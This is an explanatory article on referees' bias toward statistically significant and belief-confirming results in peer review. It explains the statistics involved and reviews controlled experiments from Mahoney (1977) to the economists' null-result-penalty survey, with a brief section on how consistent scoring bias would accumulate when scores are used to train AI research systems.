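# Referee preference for positive and belief-confirming results

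## What referees judge and what counts as a positive result

In peer review, outside experts called referees, or peer reviewers, evaluate research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Since the 1970s researchers have run experiments on referees, often by sending them invented papers, and several found that a study's result affects its score even when the question and methods stay the same. Some referees show positive-result preference, scoring a study higher because its result is positive, which roughly means that the researchers found the effect they were looking for. Some show confirmation preference, scoring a study higher because its result agrees with what they already believed.

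Editors decide what to publish partly on referees' advice, so either preference can leave readers with a skewed record of what researchers found. Developers can also train or select AI research systems based on the scores that human or machine referees give the systems' papers.

### From submission to decision

When an author submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor reads it first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor invites referees, usually two or three people who work on related problems, and each writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, often after the author has revised the manuscript and the same referees have read it again. Large computer-science conferences instead follow a fixed calendar. Several referees give numerical scores and comments, and a senior researcher uses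 them to make a decision.

Review forms vary, but most cover whether the question is worth asking, whether the methods can answer it, whether the results support the conclusions, and what the paper contributes to its field. How much the outcome should count differs from item to item. In a well-run study, the author settles the question and the methods before seeing any data, so the outcome can't make either of them better or worse. Contribution is more arguable. A trial that finds a drug that works may be more useful to doctors than one that finds another that doesn't, and an editor with limited space can fairly take that into account. Not everyone agrees. Dickersin and Chalmers (2010), in *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, quote the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote in 1956 that negative findings, however dull, often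 matter just as much as positive ones.

Referees also check less than outsiders tend to assume. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a synthesis of 52 experiments run inside working review systems, Boudreau (2026) notes that referees do not replicate a study or reanalyse its data. They rely on indirect signs, such as the choice of methods, the argument and the fit with existing knowledge. Judging by fit with existing knowledge favours results that confirm prevailing opinion, even without ill will.

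Boudreau writes the score that a referee gives a submission as

score = g(Q, A, R, S) + ε

where Q stands for the attributes of the submission, A for those of the author, R for the referee's expertise and outlook, S for the rules of the review system, and ε for random variation. Nobody knows the function g, but the notation helps to pin down the two preferences. Positive-result preference is the effect of one attribute inside Q, the result, while everything else in Q stays put. Confirmation preference is an interaction between Q and R, because the same result raises the score from one referee and lowers it from another.

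Boudreau's reading of the experiments is fairly favorable to peer review. He finds that scores depend mainly on who the referee is and what they know, and that referees are better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good papers. If he is right, a preference for certain results probably does the most damage among decent papers, where the other signs of quality are too weak to decide the outcome.

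### Significance and power

If 100 migraine patients take a supplement, another 100 take a dummy pill, and the supplement group has one and a half fewer headache days a month, chance alone could have produced the gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the supplement did nothing and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) define it similarly in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, and warn against reading it as the probability that the hypothesis is true.

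Researchers compare the p-value with a significance threshold, nearly always 0.05. They are supposed to set the threshold when they design the study, whereas they calculate the p-value from the data. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) call this difference profound in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is at or below the threshold, and null if its p-value is above it. A positive result is one that is statistically significant or that supports the hypothesis the study tested.

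The two halves of the definition of "positive" usually go together, but a result can meet one without the other. If the supplement made headaches significantly more frequent, the result would be positive by the first half but not the second. In *Addressing reporting biases*, a chapter of the Cochrane organisation's handbook for medical evidence reviews, Sterne, Egger and colleagues (2017) use "positive" as shorthand for a p-value under 0.05 and in the same sentence tell review writers not to use the label.

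They are cautious because a null result does not show that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues point out that noise can hide even a large effect in a small study, and that data which fit "no effect" usually fit many other hypotheses just as well or better. A significant effect is also not necessarily large or important, since a big enough sample will push the p-value of a trivial difference below 0.05. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these misreadings among students, teachers and researchers, including those with advanced statistical training, and journals recruit their referees from the same population.

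Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. It depends on the effect size, the sample size and the significance threshold, and researchers commonly aim for 0.8. At that level, a sound study of a real effect gives a null result one time in five. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two teams each study the same real effect with a power of 0.8, both get a significant result only 64% of the time, and in 32% of cases one does and the other doesn't. A referee who takes a null result as a sign of a badly done study will therefore often be wrong.

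### How many studies should come out positive

Power and the threshold, with one more number, give the share of studies that should reach significance if nobody selects or massages anything. The extra number is the prior, meaning the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. Then

expected share = (prior × power) + ((1 − prior) × threshold)

The first term counts real effects that studies detect. The second counts false alarms. With a prior of 0.5, a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, the share is 0.40 + 0.025, or 42.5%. Daniël Lakens lays out this case for 200 studies in *Error control*, a chapter of his online statistics textbook:

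| | No effect exists | Effect exists |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 5 | 80 |
| Not significant | 95 | 20 |

So 85 of the 200 studies get a significant result, and the most common outcome is a correct null. The share of significant results falls quickly as the hypotheses tested become less likely to be true. If only one in ten is true, 12.5% of studies should be significant. If every tested hypothesis is true, the share equals the power, so with honest reporting it cannot exceed 80% in a field whose studies have a power of 0.8.

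The table also shows that null results are less trustworthy than significant ones. Of the 115 null results, 20 are wrong (about 17%), compared with 5 of the 85 significant results (about 6%). At a power of 0.2, a null result is almost uninformative, because it raises the probability that no effect exists from 50% to only 54%. A referee can therefore reasonably give little weight to a null result from a small study. But low power is a design flaw that is visible in the methods section before the results are read, and it weakens significant results too. At a power of 0.2, one significant result in five is a false positive, so a referee who objects to the sample size only when the result is null is reacting to the result rather than the design.

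### How the two preferences come apart

The migraine trial might go to one referee who prescribes the supplement and believes in it, and another who thinks it is nonsense. If both have only a positive-result preference, both will score the significant version higher than the null version. If both have only a confirmation preference, the believer will score the significant version higher and the sceptic will score the null version higher. The psychiatrist Seymour Kety distinguished between these preferences as early as 1956, when he complained about the fate of "a negative result, or one which is inconsistent with current opinion" (quoted in Dickersin and Chalmers).

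In practice the preferences are easy to confuse, because researchers mostly test hypotheses that their colleagues find plausible. A little algebra shows how far this can mislead. Suppose every referee adds *a* points to a positive result, whatever it is about, and a further *b* points to a result that agrees with his or her own view. A believer then scores the positive version *a* + *b* points above the null version, while for a sceptic the gap is *a* − *b*. If a fraction *m* of the referees are believers, the average gap is

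*a* + *b*(2*m* − 1)

Suppose referees give no extra credit for a positive result (*a* = 0) but one extra point for a result that confirms their belief (*b* = 1), and 80% of them are believers. The positive version then scores 0.6 points higher on average, and the experimenter may report a preference for significance that no referee in the sample has. If believers and sceptics are equal in number, *b* cancels out of the average, so strong confirmation preference on both sides can look like impartial refereeing.

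The remedy is to find out what referees believe beforehand, or to choose referees whose views are well known, as the psychologist Michael Mahoney did in the 1970s, and then to randomly assign the versions within each camp. Half the sum of the two gaps gives *a*, and half their difference gives *b*. An experiment that changes only the significance of the result, without measuring what the referees believe, can show that results affect scores but not which preference is responsible.

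### Why the methods have to stay fixed

Journals hold years of scores on real submissions, but comparing the scores of significant and null papers would not isolate referees' preference for positive results, because the papers differ in other ways. Studies with larger samples and better measurements have more power, so they reach significance more often when an effect exists, and they also deserve better scores. Authors may also take more trouble over a paper they are excited about. If significant papers score higher, some unknown part of the gap reflects quality.

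Experimenters get around this by sending referees versions of a fabricated manuscript that are identical except for the feature under test. They assign the versions at random, so any gap in average scores beyond sampling error must come from that feature. This never isolates the feature completely because, as Boudreau stresses, a submission's attributes come in bundles that readers interpret together. Changing a result, for example, also means changing the abstract and the discussion, and it alters how new or useful the paper seems.

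The overall recommendation is a weak test of bias, because a referee who prefers the significant version might sincerely think it more useful. Ratings of the methods section are a better test, because both versions describe the same methods and sample size in the same words, and the result came afterwards. If referees who saw a null result rate those methods lower, the result has influenced their judgment of something it could not have changed. They could reply that a surprising result can hint at a fault the text doesn't reveal. That argument has some force when the result contradicts a great deal of solid evidence, but very little when an ordinary trial of an unproven supplement finds a null result. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, remove the problem because the referee has no result to react to.

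### Publication bias, the file drawer and p-hacking

Publication bias occurs when a study's chance of being published depends on its result. Referees and editors can cause it, but authors can also cause it on their own. Studies that authors never write up or submit, usually because the result was null, make up the file drawer.

P-hacking happens earlier, inside a single study, when a researcher tries different analyses or samples until one reaches significance. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, in *P-Curve*, distinguish publication bias, which selects whole studies, from p-hacking, which selects analyses. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that a run of published findings they could not believe led them to the idea. In their example, people would pay more for a chocolate bar shown at a 45-degree angle, but only if they scored below the median on a personality scale, and the study had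 14 participants per cell. Their best guess, rather than fraud, was that researchers ran many analyses on the same data and reported the ones that worked.

Someone who tests five unrelated outcomes where no effect exists has a 23% chance that at least one will be significant, so about 23 of the 100 no-effect studies in Lakens's table would yield a false positive instead of 5. Checking the data repeatedly and stopping when the result is significant also produces more false positives. In one of Lakens's simulations, with a true effect of zero, the p-value fell below 0.05 at 83 participants per group and then rose again. *Big little lies*, a compendium of such practices, simulates 12 of them. Referees rarely see any of this, because the manuscript contains only the analysis that the author kept, and Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values reported in that way "essentially uninterpretable".

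The worry about favoring positive results goes back at least to 1620, when Francis Bacon wrote in his *Novum Organum* that the human intellect errs in being "more moved and excited by affirmatives than by negatives". The James Lind Library reprints this translation in *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*. In 1959 Theodore Sterling went through four psychology journals and found that 286 of 294 articles, or 97%, rejected the null hypothesis. Lakens reports this count in *Bias detection*, another chapter of his textbook. By the formula, a rate of 97% would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have a power close to one. Selection is the likelier explanation, though we can't tell from a count of published papers who did the selecting.

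The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the file drawer problem in his 1979 paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. He described an extreme view in which journals publish the 5% of studies that are false positives and the other 95% stay in lab file drawers. In the formula, this is a field with a prior of zero. Rosenthal did not claim that any real field looked like this, and he showed how to calculate the number of hidden null studies needed to overturn a body of published findings. The term is still used, though methodologists have replaced his calculation with better ones.

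Referee preference also has indirect effects, including on studies that no referee reads. An author who expects referees to mark down a null result has a reason not to submit it, or to keep analysing the data until the result is no longer null.

### Scores as rewards

Developers can use scores to improve an AI system through training or selection. In training, a person or another model scores many of the system's outputs, and an algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In selection, the developer has the system write ten papers and keeps the one with the highest score, or compares several versions of the system and keeps the best. In both cases, random errors and consistent biases in the scores have very different effects. Suppose referees' scores vary randomly by two points on a ten-point scale and also run half a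 point higher for significant results. The random error matters far more to a single author awaiting a verdict. Over thousands of scored papers, however, random errors mostly cancel, so they slow training without pushing the system in any particular direction. The half-point bias is always in the same direction, so its effect accumulates and the system shifts towards whatever earns the extra half point. Selection among a handful of papers depends more on luck, since the winner is often the paper that drew a generous referee, but that luck doesn't favour any particular kind of result.

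## Experiments that changed only whether the result was significant

Around 1980 many psychologists believed that the journals of the American Psychological Association rarely accepted null results. Defenders of the journals replied that published studies were better designed than rejected ones. Atkinson, Furlong and Wampold (1982), in *Statistical significance, reviewer evaluations, and the scientific process*, tested this with three versions of one manuscript, in which the main result was significant, just short of significant, or clearly non-significant. The judges were 101 consulting editors (regular referees) from two of the association's journals in counselling and clinical psychology.

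The consulting editors were more than three times as likely to recommend rejecting the null version as the significant one, and they rejected the near miss just as often as the null. A p-value of 0.06 is almost the same evidence as a p-value of 0.04, so referees who weighed evidence in proportion would have rated the near miss much like the significant version. Their ratings of the research design also varied with the result, although the design was the same in every version. This weakens the journals' defence that the studies they publish are better designed, because that apparent superiority may partly come from referees rating a design more highly when the result is significant.

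### A fictitious article and an ethics complaint

William Epstein, a consultant in social policy, tried the method on real journals without telling them. He invented an article about children with asthma whom social workers had separated from their parents. One version concluded that separation helped and the other that it did not. The experiment covered 146 journals in social work and related disciplines, according to Serebnick's *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing*. Epstein's report on it, *Confirmational Response Bias among Social Work Journals* (1990), compares two groups of social work journals with two groups from outside the field.

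According to NCCPR's *The naked emperors of social work* (2009), 53% of the journals that received the positive version accepted it, against 14% of those that received the negative one. NCCPR is an American group that campaigns against needless foster care, so it has a stake in the story, and it doesn't give the number of journals behind the percentages. They probably describe a much smaller group than all 146 journals, because Epstein called his quantitative results tentative, and with 146 journals chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 attempts. He was firmer about the referees' reports. He thought that few of the referees at social work journals were knowledgeable, scientifically astute or objective, and that the best reports came from journals with roots in other disciplines.

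Epstein's experiment is the only one in this section that measured journals' actual decisions. It is a poor test of preference for positive results, though, because the positive version also reported that social work is effective, which most readers of these journals presumably already hoped was true. As his title suggests, Epstein was looking for confirmation preference, and his design can't separate it from preference for positive results.

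A group of editors complained to the National Association of Social Workers that Epstein should have obtained their informed consent, and in 1988 the association had to decide whether to discipline him. John Schuerman, who edited the *Social Service Review* and led the complaint, told the *New York Times* that the experiment had used up busy professionals' time and money. He also said it had done emotional harm, citing "the chagrin and embarrassment of those editors who accepted the article." His own journal had not been fooled, because an editor noticed that Epstein had copied part of the text from an earlier article. According to NCCPR, the association eventually decided that Epstein had done nothing unethical, then threatened him with new charges for talking to the press about the old ones. Epstein published a second study of the same kind in 2004.

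The complaint had some merit, because the experiment took unpaid work from many referees across 146 journals. But an editor who knows that a particular article is fake can't review it normally, so full consent would have ruined the experiment. Later experimenters found ways around this, and the best of them got the journals to take part.

### Identical methods, different scores

The most thorough experiment comes from orthopaedic surgery. Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues reported it in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), after Leopold had presented it at a 2009 congress on peer review in Vancouver. They worked with *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where Leopold was an associate editor, and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the journals warned their referees that they might receive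 a test manuscript in the following year and let them opt out. The manuscript itself was not marked as fake.

The manuscript described a randomised trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. All the patients supposedly had a dose before the operation, and half had a further 24 hours of antibiotics afterwards. One treatment did better in one version, and there was no difference between them in the other. Leopold's team picked the question because surgeons were arguing about it and either answer was equally likely to affect patient care. This weakens the argument that referees marked down the no-difference version because it was less useful. According to BioMed Central's *Publication bias* (2009), the trial also conformed to CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials. The team planted the same five subtle errors at the same places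 in both versions.

They randomly assigned 238 referees to one of the two versions, and 210 returned a review. The figures below for each journal are from Leopold's 2009 presentation.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
| *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
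| Planted errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

For the two journals together, the difference in recommendations had a p-value below 0.001, as did the difference in errors found. The p-value for the methods score was 0.005. About 20 referees advised against the no-difference version and about three against the positive one.

The two journals look different, but the lack of a statistically significant gap at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* does not show that its referees were impartial. With 50-odd referees per version at each journal, a gap of seven percentage points amounts to a difference of three or four people. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from no preference to one of about 16 points. Nearly all the referees also favored the positive version, which left little room for a preference to appear. The gap might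 have been wider at both journals with a manuscript that half the referees would turn down.

The methods score is the experiment's clearest evidence of bias, because the two methods sections matched word for word. As Leopold told Science News, even a referee who found the no-difference paper too dull to publish had no reason to grade its methods lower.

The planted errors are harder to interpret. Referees may have read the positive version less carefully, but the experimenters counted only the errors that referees mentioned in their reports, and referees may have noticed others. Boudreau makes this point about a 1998 experiment by Baxt and colleagues, who sent referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fake migraine trial with 23 planted errors. The 203 reports they got back left out 68% of the major errors. A referee who has decided to recommend acceptance may not bother to list small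 faults, while one who is leaning towards rejection looks for faults to justify it. Either way, the editor gets a longer list of faults for the null paper than for an equally flawed positive one.

Some changes to how a paper is reviewed don't affect how many errors referees find. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper that the *BMJ* had recently accepted, and Boudreau reports that the referees found about two on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names or had to sign their reports. But Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about a pattern very like Leopold's. Scandinavian referees who received a paper in English rated it higher and missed more of its planted errors than those who received it in their own language. Perhaps referees are less critical of any paper that seems good at first sight, whether because of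 a significant result or something else.

The experiment also cannot show whether referees were too harsh on the null paper, too lenient on the positive one, or both, because there was no version without a result to serve as a baseline. For error detection, I would put more weight on leniency, since even the stricter group found fewer than one in five errors.

 

### Abstracts at a psychology conference

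Referees for a conference often see far less than a full paper. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, used one such conference to show that experiments on working peer review are feasible. As its organisers, they added a dummy abstract to the real submissions. The abstract had four versions, which reported either a significant or a non-significant main result and described the study as either original or a replication of earlier work. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data, and 127 referees reviewed the abstract.

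Reviewers rated the significant version about one point higher out of ten on overall recommendation (p = 0.039). Whether the study was original or a replication made no difference. These figures come from *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* by the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, who had given the conference's keynote speech. With a p-value so close to the significance threshold, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points. Elson and his colleagues called the bias small and unlikely to have changed acceptance rates much at their conference.

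They thought the figure might be too high, because the abstracts were limited to 300 words and referees may have relied on the result for lack of other information. They thought it might also be too low, because the group behind the conference was unusually keen on open science and its members may have been more alert to publication bias than most referees.

### Economists and the null result penalty

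The largest of the experiments was a short survey and did not involve real reviewing. For *The Null Result Penalty* (2022; final version in *The Economic Journal*, 2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues invited 14,087 economists at the 200 leading institutions in their field to take part in April and May 2022, and 480 completed the survey. About a quarter were doctoral students, and roughly one in five was a journal editor or associate editor. Each read four short descriptions of studies, loosely based on real papers, and the experimenters randomly varied whether each study had found a sizeable effect or almost none.

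One description covered a trial in Texas that gave $8,000 to each of 594 low-income students and nothing extra to another 594. In the comparison group, 17% completed a degree. The money raised that share by 6.6 percentage points in one version of the description and by 1.1 in the other. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, was 2.9 points in both, so the two results were equally precise.

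The economists put a null study's chance of publication in a named journal 14.1 percentage points lower on average, roughly 43% instead of 57%. They rated its quality lower by 37% of a standard deviation and its importance lower by 33% of one. (The standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread. A drop of 37% of one would take a study from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.) They expected their colleagues to be a little harsher, rating a null study's quality 46% of a standard deviation lower. Editors penalised null results about as much as doctoral students did, and specialists in econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, penalised them too.

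The two results in the Texas example differ little. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 points in the null version and from 0.9 to 12.3 in the significant one. The null version's interval therefore includes the effect reported in the significant version. If the two results had come from separate studies, the difference between them would not be statistically significant.

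The experimenters also showed half of the economists standard errors and the other half p-values, which contain nearly the same information. With p-values, the penalty on quality was larger by 34% of a standard deviation. The penalty on the chance of publication was also larger, by 3.7 points, though that estimate is less certain (p = 0.092). Readers can see at a glance from a p-value which side of the threshold a result falls on, but they have to work it out from a standard error.

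Some descriptions included a forecast by experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, economists rated a null result's chance of publication a further 6.3 percentage points lower. When the experts had predicted almost no effect, the penalty was about the same as with no forecast. Chopra and colleagues infer that economists don't expect journals to reward surprising findings, at least when the surprise is a null. The forecasts made no clear difference to ratings of quality. Whether it is rational to trust an unexpected null less is a separate question.

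### A mistake about precision

A second survey asked 95 graduate students and early-career economists how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated the null versions 1.27 standard deviations less precise than the significant ones, although the standard errors were identical. That is by far the biggest gap in any of these experiments. Chopra and colleagues treat it as an error in statistical reasoning. A reader who doesn't know how precise a study is might reasonably take a null result as a sign of imprecision, but these respondents were shown the standard errors.

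More charitably, some respondents may have judged precision relative to the size of the estimate. A standard error of 2.9 is less than half of 6.6 but more than twice 1.1, so the null estimate is less precise in relative terms. Their answers would then reflect loose use of the word "precise" more than faulty statistics. This would still be a poor way to judge studies, because no study of a treatment that does nothing could count as precise, however many people took part.

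### Pilot studies

Penalising a null result makes least sense for pilots, which are small preliminary studies usually meant to find out whether a larger trial is feasible and worth running. In *Scientists’ perception of pilot study quality was influenced by statistical significance*, von Klinggraeff, Burkart and colleagues (2023) took the abstracts of five published pilots in obesity prevention and wrote 16 versions of each. These covered every combination of sample size (20 or 150 participants), result (significant or non-significant), design (one group or two randomised groups) and labelling (with or without wording that identified the study as a pilot).

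Von Klinggraeff and colleagues surveyed 271 behavioural scientists online. Each rated one variation of each abstract, without knowing that other variations existed. They rated studies with significant results as more rigorous, innovative and clearly written, and as more deserving of further testing. They also rated randomised studies higher on rigour and innovation, which is reasonable. Labelling a study a pilot did not change the ratings. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues conclude that reviewers may overlook other important features of a study.

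The higher rating for clear writing resembles the higher methods score in orthopaedics, since a significant p-value doesn't make writing clearer. The ratings for further testing are more worrying. If an intervention has a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), a trial with ten people in each of two groups would detect it only about 18% of the time, compared with 86% for a trial with 75 in each. Most small pilots of a useful intervention will therefore produce a null result, and a panel that takes the null as a reason not to test further would drop good ideas at the stage meant to protect them.

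### Comparing the sizes

Neuroskeptic observes that earlier experiments generally found larger effects than the conference one. That appears to be right, but the experiments measured different outcomes, and yes-or-no recommendations can't be compared directly with points on a ten-point scale or with the chance of publication in a named journal.

For two groups of about equal size, the gap in standard deviations is roughly 2*t*/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of referees and *t* is the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value. For the methods scores in orthopaedics, *t* is about 2.8 and *n* is 210, so the gap is about 0.39. For the psychology conference, *t* is about 2.1 and *n* is 127, so the gap is about 0.37.

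| Experiment | What the judges read | Year of the reviews | Rating | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues | Full manuscript, apparently real | 2008–2009 | Methods | 0.39 |
| Elson and colleagues | 300-word abstract, apparently real | 2015 | Overall | 0.37 |
| Chopra and colleagues | Short description, openly hypothetical | 2022 | Quality | 0.37 |

Agreement this close is partly luck, because each figure has a wide margin of error. For the conference, the plausible range is about 0.02 to 0.7. Still, the agreement suggests that the preference is moderate and similar in all three fields, and that the orthopaedic result looks dramatic mainly because it is often quoted as a gap in recommendations. Recommendations should differ more than methods scores, since they can fairly reflect how useful a finding seems.

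The similarity also makes it hard to tell how much the format matters. The figures don't show the result mattering most in short abstracts and least in full manuscripts, as one would expect given how much else there is to judge in a manuscript. But the psychologists' interest in open science may have offset the brevity of their abstracts. We also can't draw conclusions about change over time, because the field, format and date all differ between experiments. A real decline since 1982 could be hidden by the other differences.

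Another reason for caution is that an experiment that found no preference among referees would itself have a null result, so its authors might not have published it. The preregistered studies by Elson and colleagues and Chopra and colleagues offer some protection against this, because their plans were on record before the data came in. The older experiments were not preregistered.

### From scores to decisions

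Apart from Epstein's, these experiments measured only the judgments of referees or survey respondents, not the decisions of editors, who may discount referees' reports. Emerson and colleagues found their widest gap at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, yet Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) had found that the same journal accepted real manuscripts at similar rates whether or not the results were positive.

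The effect of a one-point penalty also depends on how close a paper is to the cut-off. Suppose three referees score each abstract, their average decides, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which is roughly what the conference figures imply. If the significant version of an abstract would normally score exactly at the cut-off, it has a 50% chance of acceptance and the null version has 26%. If the significant version would normally score four points above the cut-off, the chances are 99% and 97%. The preference therefore makes little difference at a conference that accepts nearly everything, which fits what the organisers thought of their own. At a selective journal, where many decent papers score near the cut-off, it could decide a large share of the close calls. Adding referees lowers the borderline null paper's chance further, to 18% with six, because averaging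 shrinks the random differences between referees but not the penalty they share.

The experiments also provide little evidence about manuscripts other than the ones they used. An experiment with two hundred referees can estimate very well how people react to one antibiotic trial, but their reaction to another trial may differ. Boudreau reads experiments of this kind as proof that reviewing can fail, and doubts that they explain when or why it does. That seems slightly too harsh on those with random assignment, which show that the result caused the gap for the manuscript they used. His doubt is more justified when generalizing from one manuscript to a whole literature. The economists' survey and the pilot-study experiment provide better evidence for generalizing, since each used five different studies, and the penalty in the economists' survey was similar across all five.

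The experimenters also did not sort the referees by belief, so each gap may mix a preference for positive results with a preference for belief-confirming ones, probably in different proportions. Orthopaedic surgeons disagreed about prolonged antibiotics, so much of their confirmation preference should have cancelled out. This makes the orthopaedic gap the better estimate of a preference for positive results alone. Few readers of the social work journals hoped to learn that social work fails, so confirmation preference probably accounts for more of that gap.

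## Experiments that changed whether the result agreed with the referee

A preference for results that confirm referees' beliefs is easiest to see when two versions of a paper report equally strong results and differ only in the direction of those results. The psychologist Michael Mahoney ran such an experiment more than a decade before Epstein's, and he believed it was the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) describes how he sent five versions of one invented paper to 75 referees.

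### Swapping the labels on two curves

Mahoney needed referees whose views he could predict, so he chose behaviourists, psychologists who explain behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. He took their names from the 1974 list of guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which was known for promoting behaviourist methods.

Behaviourists were then defending the use of rewards, one of their favourite techniques. Critics argued that rewards can backfire, because a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may come to value the puzzles less and lose interest when the prizes stop. The charge was serious because teachers were rewarding children for classroom work, and behaviourists denied it almost unanimously.

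The invented paper tested whether rewards reduce children's interest in an activity, using three groups of preschool children, wooden puzzles and children's books. After two weeks of ordinary play, one group spent four weeks earning toys for getting better at the puzzles. Another group had the same puzzles and books but no prizes, and the third had no puzzles, books or prizes. Six weeks later, all the children could play again without prizes, to test which of them were still interested.

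Mahoney showed the result in a figure with three curves. In one version he labelled curve A as the rewarded children and curve C as the children who had only had access to the toys. In another he swapped the two labels and the matching data, so the rewards harmed the children's interest in one version but not in the other.

Another version stopped after the methods section and gave no results. The other two reported mixed results, with one curve higher but falling, so a reader could argue either way. One version's discussion section concluded that rewards did no harm, and the other's concluded that they did.

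All five versions had the same introduction, methods and references, and an associate editor had confirmed that the introduction and methods met the journal's standards. Mahoney told the referees that the paper was meant for a book on behaviour modification, that the editor would evaluate any missing sections separately, and that they should apply the journal's usual criteria.

### What "positive" meant

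Mahoney called the version in which rewards did no harm "positive" and its mirror image "negative". These labels did not refer to statistical significance. Both versions reported the same clear difference between the same curves, so a referee who liked clear differences had no reason to prefer either. The invented study tested the hypothesis that rewards undermine interest, and the "negative" version supported it, so that version was positive by the usual definition. "Agreeable" and "disagreeable" describe the two versions better.

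Later writers have often misdescribed Mahoney's experiment. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, cites Sterling's count of significant results in psychology journals as support for a bias against negative findings, and then describes Mahoney's referees as having the same bias. Sterling counted tests that reached significance, whereas Mahoney's referees reacted to a finding they disliked. Boudreau reverses the direction of the effect, writing that Mahoney's referees gave higher scores to results confirming that rewards undermine motivation.

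### The ratings

Sixty-seven referees replied, between 12 and 14 for each version. Mahoney scored their verdicts from 0 ("poor" or "reject") to 6 ("good" or "accept"), with two grades in between.

| Average rating, 0 to 6 | Agreeable results | Disagreeable results | No results | Mixed results, agreeable discussion | Mixed results, disagreeable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
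| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

All the referees thought the topic was relevant, but they rated the methods differently depending on the results, even though the methods were word for word the same. Referees who read results that agreed with their views rated the methods slightly above "adequate", while those who read results that disagreed rated them slightly above "marginal". The first group's recommendation fell between minor and major revisions, and the second group's fell a little below major revisions.

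The version without results provides the baseline that the orthopaedic experiment lacked. Mahoney wrote that referees who saw no results were much more generous than those who did, but that is true only in comparison with referees who saw disagreeable or mixed results. The paper without results got a recommendation score of 3.4, almost the same as the agreeable paper. This suggests that referees gave an unfinished paper the benefit of the doubt and withdrew it when the results went against their views. The methods ratings are inconclusive, since the paper without results scored about halfway between the agreeable and disagreeable papers.

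Mixed results did worst of all. They were the closest thing in the experiment to a null result, so the referees may have preferred clear findings as well as agreeable ones. However, the mixed versions had a discussion section and the clear-cut versions did not, which gave referees of the mixed versions something extra to object to. An agreeable discussion didn't help. The mixed version with a behaviourist conclusion got 0.5, against 1.4 for the one with the opposite conclusion, though a gap that size could easily be chance.

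The referees had put effort into their reviews. One calculated an analysis of variance by hand from the fabricated data, and another wrote almost 2,000 words. But they judged the two versions very differently. One referee called the version that agreed with the referees' views "a very fine study", while one who read the other version found "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to start. Mahoney later told the referees about the deception, and 57 replied. Thirteen were unhappy, mostly about being deceived, and only four said they had been suspicious.

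### Eight children in groups of three

Mahoney unintentionally tested whether referees spot mistakes, because he overlooked a typing error. The methods section said the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed 12 children.

Of the referees who read the agreeable results, 25% mentioned the contradiction, compared with 71.4% of those who read the disagreeable results. Given the group sizes, that is three of 12 and ten of 14. The p-value is just under 0.05. Boudreau says that Mahoney inserted the contradiction deliberately and that 31% of the first group found it, but Mahoney's paper is the better authority on both points.

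Among the referees who saw no results, 35.7% noticed, about as few as with the agreeable version. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they never saw the table with 12 children in it and so had only one chance to notice. Still, it fits the recommendations, where referees also behaved unusually when the results were disagreeable. The mixed versions are harder to explain. When the discussion was agreeable, 53.8% of referees noticed the error, and when it was disagreeable, 28.6% did, which is the reverse of what we would expect if referees preferred results that confirmed their beliefs. These groups were small enough for that to be chance, but the main comparison could also be chance, since it was unplanned and only just significant. The main comparison is more believable because Emerson and colleagues later found the same thing with far more referees, who reported more of the planted errors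 when the trial showed no difference.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Boudreau regards Mahoney's study as an important precursor that shows confirmation preference is possible but does not measure it. His main reasons are that the groups were small, the referees agreed little with one another, and psychologists were divided over rewards, so some referees may have welcomed the results meant to contradict their views.

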